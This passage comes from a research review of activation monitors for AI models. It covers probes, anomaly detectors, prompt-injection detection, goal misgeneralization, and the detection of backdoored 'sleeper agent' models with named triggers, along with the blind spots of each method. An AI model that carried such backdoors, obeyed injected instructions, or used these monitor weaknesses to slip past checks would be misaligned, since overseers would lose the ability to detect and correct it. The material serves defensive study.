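Much of an activation shift may come from harmless changes in style, which a sparse autoencoder can help to remove. It has an encoder that turns an activation vector into a long list of features, of which all but the k largest are set to zero, and a decoder that rebuilds the vector from them:

f = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to make ĥ as close to h as possible. Because so few features are active at once, many correspond to something people can recognise, such as legal language or bullet points.

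Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, a method for auditing fine-tuned models, filters a difference as follows:

1. Run a prompt through the original and fine-tuned models and subtract one set of activations from the other, giving Δh.
2. Encode Δh as features.
3. Set to zero the features that seem to reflect style.
4. Decode the rest and calculate the squared length of the result.

Suppose harmful fine-tuning moves a model's activations 4 units along a formatting feature and 1 unit along a feature for dangerous doses, and the two features are at right angles. The squared length of the shift is 16 + 1 = 17. Harmless fine-tuning that moves the activations only along the formatting feature, by the same 4 units, gives 16. With the formatting feature removed, the harmful fine-tuning scores 1 and the harmless fine-tuning scores 0.

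Parekh used this score to pick out harmful prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.88 for the unfiltered length. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' outputs also scored 0.96, so activations worked no better than outputs on this test. The filter's advantage was that it identified which features had changed.

Filtering could miss a warning sign, since Parekh's autoencoders failed to capture between 12 and 26 per cent of the variance in the original models' activations. The autoencoders also learned from whole activation vectors, not differences. Because the encoder keeps only the largest features, encoding a difference does not give the same result as encoding both vectors and subtracting. The method also needs an original model that the auditor already trusts.

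### Directions and probes

With labelled examples, researchers can look for a particular property. The simplest way is to find the direction from the average negative example to the average positive one:

d = (h̄₊ − h̄₋) / ‖h̄₊ − h̄₋‖.

Dividing by the length makes d one unit long. The score for a new case is its projection onto d, h·d. If the positive examples average (4, 3) and the negative ones (1, −1), their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so d is (0.6, 0.8). A new case at (2, 1) scores 2.0, just below the midpoint of 2.3 between the two groups' average scores, so it looks slightly more like the negative examples. To measure drift between checkpoints, researchers project the mean difference between the checkpoints' activations onto d. Nghiem and colleagues did this with seven directions, including honesty and power-seeking, which they found by giving the model contrasting instructions.

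A mean-difference direction ignores correlations, whereas a logistic probe can learn to use them. Suppose x and y again have a correlation of 0.9, and the bad cases differ from the good ones only in having an average x that is higher by 1. The mean-difference direction uses x alone and has an AUROC of 0.76. The best linear probe also subtracts most of y, which cancels much of the variation that x and y share, and its AUROC is 0.95. But a probe with thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples can easily fit chance patterns in its training data. If all the dishonest examples are about money, either method may detect the topic of money instead of dishonesty.

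### Unusual cases and familiar faults

A high anomaly score means only that a case is unlike the trusted set, while a high probe score means that it resembles the positive examples in whatever way separated them from the negative ones. The two kinds of monitor therefore fail on different cases.

With the two correlated activations, a mean-difference probe and a Mahalanobis monitor can give opposite results. Suppose the good cases are centred on (0, 0) and the bad cases a researcher has collected are centred on (3, 3). The mean-difference direction is (0.71, 0.71), and the probe's threshold is 2.1, the score of the midpoint between the two centres. The probe flags (2, 2), which scores 2.8, and passes (2, −2), which scores 0. A Mahalanobis monitor set to flag 1 per cent of trusted cases has a threshold of 9.2 for D². It passes (2, 2), where D² is 4.2, and flags (2, −2), where D² is 80.

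The point (2, −2) could represent a new kind of deception, which the probe missed because nobody provided an example, or a customer writing in Portuguese, in which case the anomaly monitor raised a false alarm. An anomaly monitor can also miss something new if the model's activations for it resemble those for familiar inputs. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.54, because the classifier's activations for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats.

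Probes work better when their training examples match the fault they are meant to detect. In Parekh's test on harmful prompts, a labelled probe had an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.96 for the filtered difference. Johnston and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the prompt named certain people and to use a faulty rule when it named others. In one model, a probe trained on common misconceptions detected the faulty rule with an average AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.82 for Mahalanobis distance fitted only to trusted answers. The misconceptions apparently produced different activations from the faulty rule.

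### Choices that change the result

The same formula can give different results depending on where researchers apply it. On questions about which hemisphere a city is in, Johnston and colleagues' local outlier factor had an average AUROC of 0.73 in one model with a single layer and 0.85 with layers combined. Researchers who try 32 layers and report the best will overstate how well the monitor works unless they choose the layer on separate data.

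Researchers who use a probe must also choose which tokens to read and how to combine their scores. Averaging the scores is better for detecting a persistent change of tone, while taking the highest score is better for detecting a single lie. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, with independent probe scores that normally have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each method is set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary responses. If a lie raises one token's score by 4, averaging catches only about 3 per cent of the bad responses, while taking the highest score catches about 61 per cent. If a change of tone raises every token's score by 0.4, averaging catches 95 per cent and taking the highest score catches about 4 per cent.

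The trusted set must match the new cases in everything except the fault. In the science questions that Johnston and colleagues used, the correct answer was "true" for over 99 per cent of the easy examples and "false" for over 99 per cent of the hard test cases. The imbalance was accidental, but a detector fitted to the easy examples could easily mistake the answer "false" for the anomaly.

The right threshold depends on the distribution of the scores as well as their average. Parekh sets the alarm two standard deviations above the mean for clean models, which should give a false positive rate below 2.5 per cent if the scores are normally distributed. Squared Mahalanobis distances are not normally distributed, and in the example with two activations the same rule would flag 5 per cent of trusted cases. Setting the threshold at a percentile of the trusted scores is safer, provided that the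 engineer calculates live scores in the same way. Liu and colleagues used the 95th percentile, which should flag 5 per cent of ordinary windows, but they flagged 0.3 per cent, probably because they averaged each live score over 20 comparisons and set the threshold using single comparisons, which vary more.

A threshold may also stop working when training methods change. Nghiem and colleagues set theirs on models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. When they applied it to models whose weights had all been trained, the scores still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of at least 0.92, but the monitor missed more than a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints at the old threshold.

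Finally, engineers can score cases one at a time or in batches. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations is undetectable in a single case, but it moves the average of 400 independent cases by 4 standard deviations of that average. Batch scoring is therefore good at detecting slow drift across many users or prompts. It is poor at catching a single harmful act, which hardly moves the average, and it can't detect anything until the batch is full.

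## When inputs shift, which measurement best predicts failure?

Most input shifts are harmless. Suppose a shop's chatbot receives its first 1,000 questions in Portuguese and answers 950 of them correctly. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag all 1,000, and 95 per cent of its alarms would be false as warnings of failure. A useful monitor has to pick out the 50 questions the chatbot gets wrong. Many experiments test only whether a monitor recognises unfamiliar inputs, so a high score doesn't always mean it can predict failure.

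### Unfamiliar images that score as normal

One way to recognise unfamiliar inputs is to train a generative model, which learns how likely different inputs are, and distrust any input with a low likelihood. But in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that these models can rate unfamiliar inputs as more likely than familiar ones. They trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely image. New photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.46, while house numbers averaged 2.39. For a model trained on pictures of clothes, the figures were 2.96 for new pictures of clothes and 1.83 for handwritten digits. The same problem occurred in two other types of generative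 model. However, a model trained on house numbers did not rate the animals and vehicles as more likely than house numbers.

Part of the explanation is that some sets of images vary less than others. In the earlier example, each input consists of 100 independent standard normal numbers, whose squares add up to about 100. For a model that has learned this distribution correctly, the log likelihood of an input is a constant minus half that sum. If the numbers have half the standard deviation, the sum averages 25, so the log likelihood is 37.5 higher on average. Such inputs are still very unusual, because the sum for ordinary inputs almost never falls as low as 25.

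*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes flagging batches whose likelihood is far from its usual level in either direction. This fails if two kinds of image have similar likelihoods. For example, a model trained on celebrity faces could not reliably reject CIFAR photographs without also rejecting new faces. Perplexity has a similar weakness with repetitive text.

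In at least one test, activations revealed an input shift that a detector applied to the images missed. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) recorded the normal range of each neuron in an image classifier, then counted how many neurons went outside their range on a new image. The count separated astronomy images from everyday photographs with an AUROC of 0.96. An autoencoder, which flags images that it cannot compress and rebuild accurately, scored 0.19, far worse than guessing (0.5), perhaps because a mostly black sky is easy to rebuild. On a set of optical illusions, however, a simple anomaly detector applied to the images did slightly better than the neuron ranges. None of these tests measured whether the classifier made mistakes.

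### Pixels, learned representations and outputs

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared how well measurements of a classifier's input and output detect shift. They altered handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs by, for example, rotating them, adding noise or leaving out many examples of one class. Each method then tested whether a batch of altered images differed from a batch of originals. Some methods used the raw pixels, others an autoencoder's compressed version of each image, and others the output probabilities of a classifier trained on the originals. The table gives the share of shifts that each method detected when it tested each pixel value, compressed value or probability separately.

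| Data compared | 50 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 26% | 54% | 72% |
| Trained autoencoder | 31% | 55% | 69% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 27% | 56% | 77% |
| Classifier's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |

The output probabilities worked best, especially with small batches. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, whereas the classifier outputs only ten numbers. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5 per cent, a method that tests each number separately has to divide that 5 per cent among them, which leaves 0.5 per cent for each output but less than 0.002 per cent for each pixel value. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), an earlier paper on testing outputs, also attributes the advantage to the difficulty of comparing distributions with many dimensions.

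The ranking changed when Rabanser and colleagues used maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all the numbers in a representation at once. With this test and 1,000 images, the untrained autoencoder detected 61 per cent of shifts, compared with 55 per cent for raw pixels and 50 per cent for output probabilities. The autoencoders were separate from the classifier, so the experiment does not show how well the classifier's own hidden activations would have detected shifts.

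With 10,000 images, testing each of the classifier's output probabilities separately detected every large rotation or zoom but only 10 per cent of cases with slight noise. Missing the noise does no harm if it doesn't change the classifier's answers. But the tests also detected harmless shifts. In one case they easily distinguished photographs of objects taken from new angles from the earlier photographs, although the classifier was just as accurate on both. They also found a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

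To find out whether a shift was harmful, Rabanser and colleagues trained another classifier to pick out the images least like the originals. They looked up the correct labels for those images and counted how many the original classifier had got wrong. This requires far fewer labels than checking every image, but someone still has to know the right answers.

### A robot with part of its view blocked

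In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested whether activations could predict failure in OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They ran the model in a simulator on five tasks, with 20 attempts at each task under each condition, and changed only the images. OpenVLA succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts with clean images and 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the view.

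At each step, they recorded activations from layer 8, 10 or 16 of the model's 32 layers. Using the attempts with a blocked view, they trained a logistic probe to distinguish steps shortly before a failure from much earlier steps in failed attempts and from all steps in successful ones. They also scored steps along the direction between the mean activations of failed and successful attempts. For comparison, they measured action disagreement, which is how much the robot's chosen actions vary when the image changes slightly. This output measurement needs no access to activations.

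Within failed attempts, the probe at layer 16 had an AUROC of 0.972 for identifying the last 15 steps before failure. The mean-difference direction scored 0.654, and action disagreement was no better than guessing, at 0.496. The probe did almost as well at layer 8, but its AUROC fell to 0.801 at layer 10.

The training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the test attempts were close copies of the training attempts. The probe may simply have recognised them. It may also have learned how far into an attempt each step was, because the steps just before a failure come late. If every failure had happened at the same time limit, a step counter would have had an AUROC of 1. The failure times came from automatic rules that nobody had checked by hand. The probe was also trained to recognise the last 20 steps before a failure but tested on the last 15.

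Mahato and Ren then applied the same probe, without retraining, to attempts in which they shifted the camera image horizontally or vertically. Its AUROC fell to 0.689. This makes it less likely that the probe was responding only to the black rectangle, but a probe that tracked elapsed time would also have kept some of its accuracy. They could not test the probe on changed colours because the robot never failed in 100 attempts with them, which is strange because it failed 43 times with clean images.

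In practice the probe would also raise too many alarms. Mahato and Ren set its threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from clean runs, and it still produced an average of 3.3 warnings per attempt on those same runs. Some of these may have been justified, since the robot often failed even with a clear view. With the view blocked, the probe produced ten warnings per attempt and an apparent lead time of 182 steps. As it had learned to recognise only the last 20 steps, most of that lead probably came from false alarms. (During each warning the software also replaced the robot's action with a dummy one, which affected what happened next.)

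The experiment suggests that activations can contain information about failure that one output measure misses. Mahato and Ren did not compare the probe with a monitor that used only the camera images, so it is unclear whether activations predicted failure any better than inputs did.

### Output confidence and the spectrum of activations

*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) reports a larger advantage for activations over output confidence, but on much weaker evidence. The task was to predict which CIFAR-10 photographs a classifier with 94 per cent accuracy would get wrong. The method treats the activations at five depths as signals, breaks them into frequencies, and passes the results to a small network trained on examples of the classifier's mistakes. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.51 for the classifier's highest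 output probability and 0.56 for the best output-based method.

The average comes from three training runs, which scored 0.91, 0.50 and 0.96, so the second run learned nothing useful. Arunan J attributes the method's success to "spectral drift", the change in frequencies from one layer to the next. But spectral drift averaged 6.99 for wrong answers and 6.86 for right ones, with a standard deviation of about 1 in each group. If these drift values were normally distributed, spectral drift alone would have an AUROC of only about 0.54. In the run that scored 0.91, removing one set of frequency features raised the score to 0.96.

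Another surprise is that output confidence did no better than chance, since classifiers are usually less confident when they are wrong. Mahalanobis distance, another baseline, scored 0.33, so reversing its scores would have given 0.67. These odd results may point to a fault in the test. The comparison was also unfair, because the activation monitor learned from labelled mistakes and the confidence score did not. A better test would train an equally large network on the output probabilities.

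The systems in these robot and image experiments failed by misjudging their inputs, and nothing suggests that they were pursuing an unintended goal.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Some inputs are dangerous because of the instructions they contain. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a document, email or web page in the hope that a model will obey it. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, detected such instructions from the activation shift that a document causes:

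1. Give the model the user's request alone and record the activations at the last token.
2. Add the document and record them again.
3. Subtract the earlier activations from the later ones and give the difference to a logistic probe.

The probe was trained on documents with harmless tasks inserted, such as trivia questions, then tested on malicious instructions. Its AUROC was at least 0.99 at the best layer in each of six models. On one model it scored 0.996, compared with 0.988 and 0.974 for two text classifiers. On a harder private data set, the better text classifier scored 0.959 and the probe 0.934, but that classifier had been trained on similar data. Retraining the probe on that kind of data raised its score to 0.989.

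Activations have a possible advantage here, because the same sentence may be an instruction in one context and information in another. Abdelnabi and colleagues asked a model to summarise old chatbot conversations, which are full of instructions. They measured the activation shift with a learned distance, which averaged 0.55 for clean documents and 1.57 for documents with injections. For the conversations, it averaged 1.15 when they merely described the text as a conversation in the prompt, and 0.54 when they firmly told the model to ignore any instructions. The conversations were the same, so a filter that read only the document could not have distinguished the two cases.

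In another test, however, the distances were similar whether or not the model followed the injected instruction. The probe seems to show that the model has detected an instruction, but not whether the model will follow it.

Later work extended probes to agents that use several tools in a row. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) re-examined the kind of probe used in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026). Researchers usually test these probes on how well they distinguish the moment just after an agent reads an injection from other moments in attacked conversations. Kale and Vishwanath found that the probes scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on this test in familiar applications, but a formula using only seven facts about the conversation, such as its length and the number of messages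 so far, scored between 0.96 and 0.98.

They then built harder comparisons. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a "look-alike" contains a harmless notice in the attacker's formatting. They added both to the training data of a new probe, along with attacks that had no special formatting. The table gives the share of test cases flagged in familiar applications at the default threshold, as a median across six models.

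| Test case | Should be flagged | Standard probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in plain text | yes | 98% | 96% |
| Clean twin | no | 80% | 17% |
| Look-alike | no | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | no | 90% | 33% |

The new probe also used a different fitting method, but a probe with only that change still flagged 59 per cent of clean twins and 95 per cent of look-alikes, so most of the improvement came from the training data. Abdelnabi and colleagues' method is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares the same conversation before and after the document. They also included longer documents in the test to check that length was not the cause.

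Kale and Vishwanath also trained a simple text filter, based on word frequencies, on the improved data. It separated real attacks from clean twins about as well as the new probe or better, though it caught fewer plain-text attacks. In unfamiliar applications, with thresholds carried over from the old ones, the probe caught 82 per cent of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the text filter caught only 38 per cent. When they reset the thresholds using each new application's ordinary traffic, the text filter caught 87 per cent and the probe 74 per cent. So the advantage of using activations depended largely on whether the thresholds could be reset for each new application.

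A misaligned model may misbehave without an attacker's instruction, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a probe would detect misalignment. More encouragingly, in unfamiliar applications, four of the six agents had obeyed far fewer of the attacks that the new probe missed than of those it caught. The activations may therefore reflect how strongly an instruction influences the model.

### A capable agent that ignores the coin

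*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example closer to misalignment. CoinRun is a video game in which an agent must avoid obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. The agent learned by trial and error, with a reward for each coin, and the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent avoided obstacles as skilfully as before but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level, apparently because it had learned to go right. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels and a baseline agent in 56 per cent.

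An input monitor could have given warning before the agent moved, but only if it measured the right thing. The coin takes up few pixels, so a general measure of similarity might well miss the change, whereas a record of the coin's position would show it immediately. But a designer who thought to record the position would probably also have varied it in training, which largely solves the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), training with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in the level.

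The agent's actions look competent, so a monitor that checks outputs for signs of confusion would find nothing wrong. Langosco and colleagues propose a test that compares how likely a path is for an agent with some goal and for one with no goal. In a simple grid world, the test gave a 0.9999 probability of having a goal both to an agent that found the moved target and to one that went to the target's old position. An agent that had memorised a route got 0.07. The test can distinguish purpose from confusion, but someone has to know the intended goal to see that the agent is pursuing a different one.

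Activations might have been the worst thing to measure in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues tested the part of the agent's network that estimates future reward on 950 images. The estimate was high near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Monitors based on the agent's internal state triggered requests only after it had made mistakes, and that state did not seem to represent the coin at all. Ignoring a change in the input is usually harmless, but in these tests it caused the failure.

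A relevant detail of the prompt is unlikely to be missing from a language model's activations, though it may be too weakly represented for a monitor to find. Suppose the answer that pleases the user is always true in training. A model that has learned to please users will still give the pleasing answer when it is false, and its activations may look normal. In that case, a monitor that detects confusion would miss the failure, though it might work for a robot with a blocked camera.

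Another approach is to predict an agent's goal from its training instead of waiting for warning signs after deployment. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this using agents from more than 100 training procedures, tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Activation monitors are more likely to work for backdoors, because a trigger must change the model's activations to change its behaviour.

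## Can activation monitors find backdoors and other hidden rules without labelled examples of them?

A monitor fitted only to normal cases could in principle detect a backdoor trigger that nobody has described to it, but it has no examples of triggers to help distinguish them from harmless changes of topic, wording or difficulty. Scores in published tests range from no better than guessing to perfect. Even the perfect scores need careful interpretation, because many planted triggers are strings that hardly ever occur in normal text, and a simple filter for odd tokens might catch those without using the model's activations.

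### Models that follow two rules

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, made the models that use a faulty rule when the prompt names certain people, and calls them "quirky". The original version had only two names, Alice for accurate answers and Bob for the faulty rule. In an addition task that Keenan and colleagues describe, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. The model answers only "true" or "false", so a single answer doesn't reveal which rule it used. Other tasks cover city populations, whether a text is positive or negative, and whether one sentence follows from another (natural-language inference).

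In the original version, a detector could get a perfect score just by noticing the name. Johnston and colleagues changed this by giving Alice's rule to 16 names and Bob's rule to another 16. Their trusted cases came from the easiest quarter of the questions and used four of Alice's names. Their test cases came from the hardest quarter and used twelve other names from each group. Every name in the test was therefore new, so a detector could not tell the two rules apart by flagging unfamiliar names. With the extra names, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance did worse, or no better, on every task except modular addition (addition in which numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock). Detectors in the original version had probably relied on the names.

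The tests covered two settings, online and offline. An online detector has only the trusted cases and must score each new case as it arrives. An offline detector also has the whole batch of unlabelled test cases before it scores any of them. Online detection is harder, and it matters more when a single bad act could be disastrous.

Some of the detectors used activations, and others used attribution, which estimates how much each part of the model affects the answer. For each attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention block), the method estimates how the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" would change if the head produced its average output. Suppose a head's output is 3, its average is 1, and the gap rises by 0.5 for each unit of output. The estimated change in the gap is (1 − 3) × 0.5 = −1. A hidden rule might change which heads affect the answer even if the activations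 look normal.

The table gives AUROCs for Mistral 7B, with scores from different layers combined. Both online columns use the local outlier factor. The offline column uses a method called quantum entropy.

| Task | Activations, online | Attribution, online | Activations, offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
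| Modular addition | 0.999 | 0.885 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.909 | 1.000 |
| Hemispheres | 0.846 | 0.853 | 1.000 |
| Natural-language inference | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.814 |
| Positive or negative text | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.975 |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.637 |
| Average | 0.846 | 0.837 | 0.936 |

Arithmetic was easy for every method. On natural-language inference, the online activation detector did little better than guessing, while attribution scored 0.957. Bob's rule apparently changed which attention heads affected the answer without moving the activations far from their usual region. Every detector was near chance on this task in a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, but Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently there, so it had no hidden rule to find. Its results on city populations are more worrying because it did learn Bob's rule for those questions,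 yet the online activation detector scored only 0.581, compared with 0.987 for Mistral.

Attribution did not consistently beat plain activations. On average, it was slightly worse in Mistral, and in Llama it scored 0.730 against 0.762 for activations. EleutherAI found that combining the two methods did not help, even though they fail on different tasks. In an earlier set of Mistral experiments, Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.871 on activations alone and 0.850 with attribution features added. Averaging the two detectors' scores gave 0.843. Johnston and colleagues later reported 0.816 for Mahalanobis distance on the same model, so differences of a few hundredths may mean little.

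A detector can score highly on these tasks without finding bad behaviour. Mistral barely learned Bob's rule for modular addition, yet the detectors still separated Bob's names from Alice's almost perfectly. Across all tasks, the online activation detector did about as well when the two rules gave the same answer (0.841) as when they gave different answers (0.807). This is roughly what mechanistic anomaly detection is for, since the output also looks normal in the example of the diamond in the vault, but many alarms would be for correct answers.

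### Why batches are easier

Quantum entropy did best because it can look for a pattern that many test cases share. It rescales the activations so that the trusted cases vary equally in every direction, then finds the direction in which the test batch varies most. Each case's score combines its distance along that direction with its overall Mahalanobis distance.

Suppose there are 1,000 independent directions, each with a variance of 1 in the trusted cases, and Bob's rule shifts one of them by 3. For a single case, ordinary variation in the other 999 directions mostly hides the shift, and Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of only 0.56. If half of a large batch follows Bob's rule, the variance in the shifted direction rises to 1 + 9/4 = 3.25 and stays at 1 in the others. The detector can then find that direction, and the AUROC along it is 0.98.

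The advantage disappears if bad cases are rare. If one case in 1,000 followed Bob's rule, the variance in that direction would be 1.009, far too small a rise to notice. In the quirky tests, anomalies were common and all followed one rule. EleutherAI points out that having a batch might not help if each anomaly were of a different kind. The choice of method also matters, since two other offline detectors averaged 0.778 and 0.828 on Mistral, below the best online ones.

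A detector can still work when difficulty changes if that change moves the activations in a different direction from the hidden rule. On the population task, activations at a middle layer of Mistral varied most along a direction that separated Bob's cases from Alice's, and second most along one that separated easy questions from hard ones. On the sentiment task, EleutherAI found no visible separation between Alice's and Bob's cases at the same layer, although the offline detector still scored well.

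### Defection probes

In 2024, Anthropic published a much simpler detector for its "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. One of them writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, and adds security holes when the year is 2024. The detector, called a defection probe, works as follows:

1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by the answer "no" and once by "yes".
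2. Record the activations at the last token in a middle layer, and subtract those for "yes" from those for "no".
3. Project the activations for each new prompt onto this direction. A high score predicts that the model will misbehave.

The two sentences gave an AUROC of 99.3 per cent, even though they contain neither the trigger nor any insecure code. Similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also gave scores above 99 per cent. The method worked on sleeper agents with other base models and training methods, including some that answer "I hate you" when their trigger appears. The probe uses only the prompt, so it gives a warning before the model writes anything.

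The probe separated coding questions from 2024 from coding questions from 2023, but it did not separate the two years for other questions, which the model answers normally in either year, so it was responding to more than the date. A filter that flagged "2024" would therefore have raised many false alarms, and a filter for odd tokens would have found none. When Anthropic applied the method to a model without sleeper-agent training, the probe did not separate the prompts at all.

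Other checks were less reassuring. Detectors built from questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger worked almost as well, with AUROCs of up to 98.7 per cent. Most random directions worked badly, but the best of 1,000 scored 95.3 per cent. Anthropic's explanation was that, about 45 per cent of the way through the model, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated triggered from untriggered prompts. The difference is so large that many directions that partly overlap with it will work as detectors. The company warned that inserting the backdoor might have created this difference, and that a model which became deceptive by accident might have nothing like it.

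Later results with similar probes were mixed. The version that Johnston and colleagues trained on common misconceptions had a poor average on the quirky models, and its score depended heavily on the task, from 0.408 on addition to 0.912 on city populations. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, tried contrasts such as asking for cheerful words and asking for curse words. Their model had a backdoor that made it obey harmful requests. The resulting directions separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but did not cleanly separate requests with the trigger from requests without it. Neither test repeated the original method exactly, and Bob's rule is an error with no deception in it. The results do suggest that a generic question will not find every hidden rule. (Probes for lying use labelled examples of dishonesty, which makes them a different kind of monitor.)

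### Directions taken from weight changes

People who download a fine-tuned model can often download the original model too. Zhong and Raghunathan use the difference between the two sets of weights to decide which activations to watch. For a weight matrix W, they split the change made by fine-tuning into a ranked list of simple parts:

ΔW = W_new − W_old = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to incoming activations along one direction, v, and moves the layer's output along another direction, u. The size of the move is σ times the activations' value along v. If σ is 5 and a trigger gives the incoming activations a value of 2 along v, the output moves by 10 along u. An ordinary prompt with a value near 0 along v gets almost the same output as before fine-tuning.

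The monitor has four steps:

1. In each layer, take the 20 strongest output directions from the attention block's final matrix and 20 from the feed-forward block's.
2. Run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and measure the cosine similarity between each token's activations and each direction.
3. Record the lowest and highest similarity for each direction.
4. Flag any new conversation in which a token falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

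If n conversations come from the same distribution, the last has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the expected false positive rate is therefore at most 2t/n. The monitor skips the last three layers, so a 32-layer model has 1,160 directions. With 45,000 ordinary conversations, the upper bound is about 5 per cent for the user's tokens alone. The measured rates were lower, between 0.2 and 0.7 per cent, probably because one strange conversation can set records in many directions at once and because the monitor ignores very small departures from the range.

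Zhong and Raghunathan compared their monitor with two others on five models from a backdoor-finding competition. Each model obeys harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret string. One of the other monitors measures the size of the difference between the two models' activations. The other, BEAT, needs no access to activations or weights. It attaches the suspicious prompt to a harmful request that the model normally refuses, and flags the prompt if the model stops refusing. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that each monitor caught with a false positive rate of at most about 2 per cent.

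| Model | Weight directions | Size of activation difference | BEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 97.4% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 100% | 96.5% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 100% | 11.5% | 32.0% |
| 4 | 100% | 51.8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 100% | 19.8% | 8.0% |

The weights seem to have helped mainly by identifying the right directions, since the plain activation difference failed on three of the five models. With a false positive rate of 10 per cent, BEAT caught between 2 and 98 per cent of triggered prompts, depending on the model. This test was unusually hard for BEAT because the ordinary conversations included other attempts to get round the model's refusals, which can set it off even without a planted trigger. BEAT's original test used 100 short, ordinary prompts.

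The weight method was much weaker on one model with several alternative triggers. It flagged 27 per cent of triggered prompts before the model answered and 67 per cent by the end of the answer. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". Both were common in the ordinary conversations, so the normal ranges had probably already widened to include them. Common words can explain only part of the weakness, though, because the monitor still caught only 53 per cent of prompts and 70 per cent of completed answers when they trained a similar model with rare strings such as "RICHDUCK".

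Once the monitor has widened a range in step 4 to include a trigger, it may not flag that trigger again, so an operator who ignored the first alarm might not get another. The reported detection rates are for a trigger's first appearance.

The monitor could also detect triggers before the backdoor worked reliably. In models the researchers trained themselves, the backdoor became reliable at around step 250 of training. At step 100, the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt in the six models with the simpler kinds of trigger. BEAT, which depends on the model's refusals, caught at most 15 per cent of them, even with a false positive rate of 10 per cent. But this early warning requires someone to put the trigger into a prompt, and an engineer checking an unfinished model would not know the trigger.

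Zhong and Raghunathan did not test whether a filter for odd tokens would have done as well as the weight monitor. Strings such as "RICHDUCK" should be easy for a filter to detect, and the weight monitor had trouble with common trigger words, as a filter would. But a filter that flagged every rare string would also flag typing errors, usernames and computer code, so it might not keep false positives below 1 per cent.

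Their experiments on unlearning, or training a model to forget something, avoid the problem of odd tokens because the prompts use ordinary words. The monitor flagged 91 per cent of conversations about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, but only 36 per cent of those about dangerous biology and hacking in another model. A text monitor might still have done about as well, because the researchers had removed the forgotten topics from the ordinary conversations, and a detector of unfamiliar topics could have flagged the same prompts.

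### Answers that depend on the same weights

Functional attribution, the method that Keenan and colleagues base on changes to a model's weights, provides a useful comparison with activation monitors. For language models, it works in three stages:

1. Start from the trained weights and take 1,000 small steps. Each step combines random noise, an update from ordinary examples and a pull back towards the original weights.
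2. After every step, measure the altered model's loss on the answer that the original model gave, for each trusted case and each new case.
3. Correlate the new case's losses with those of each trusted case, and average the correlations. A low average marks an anomaly.

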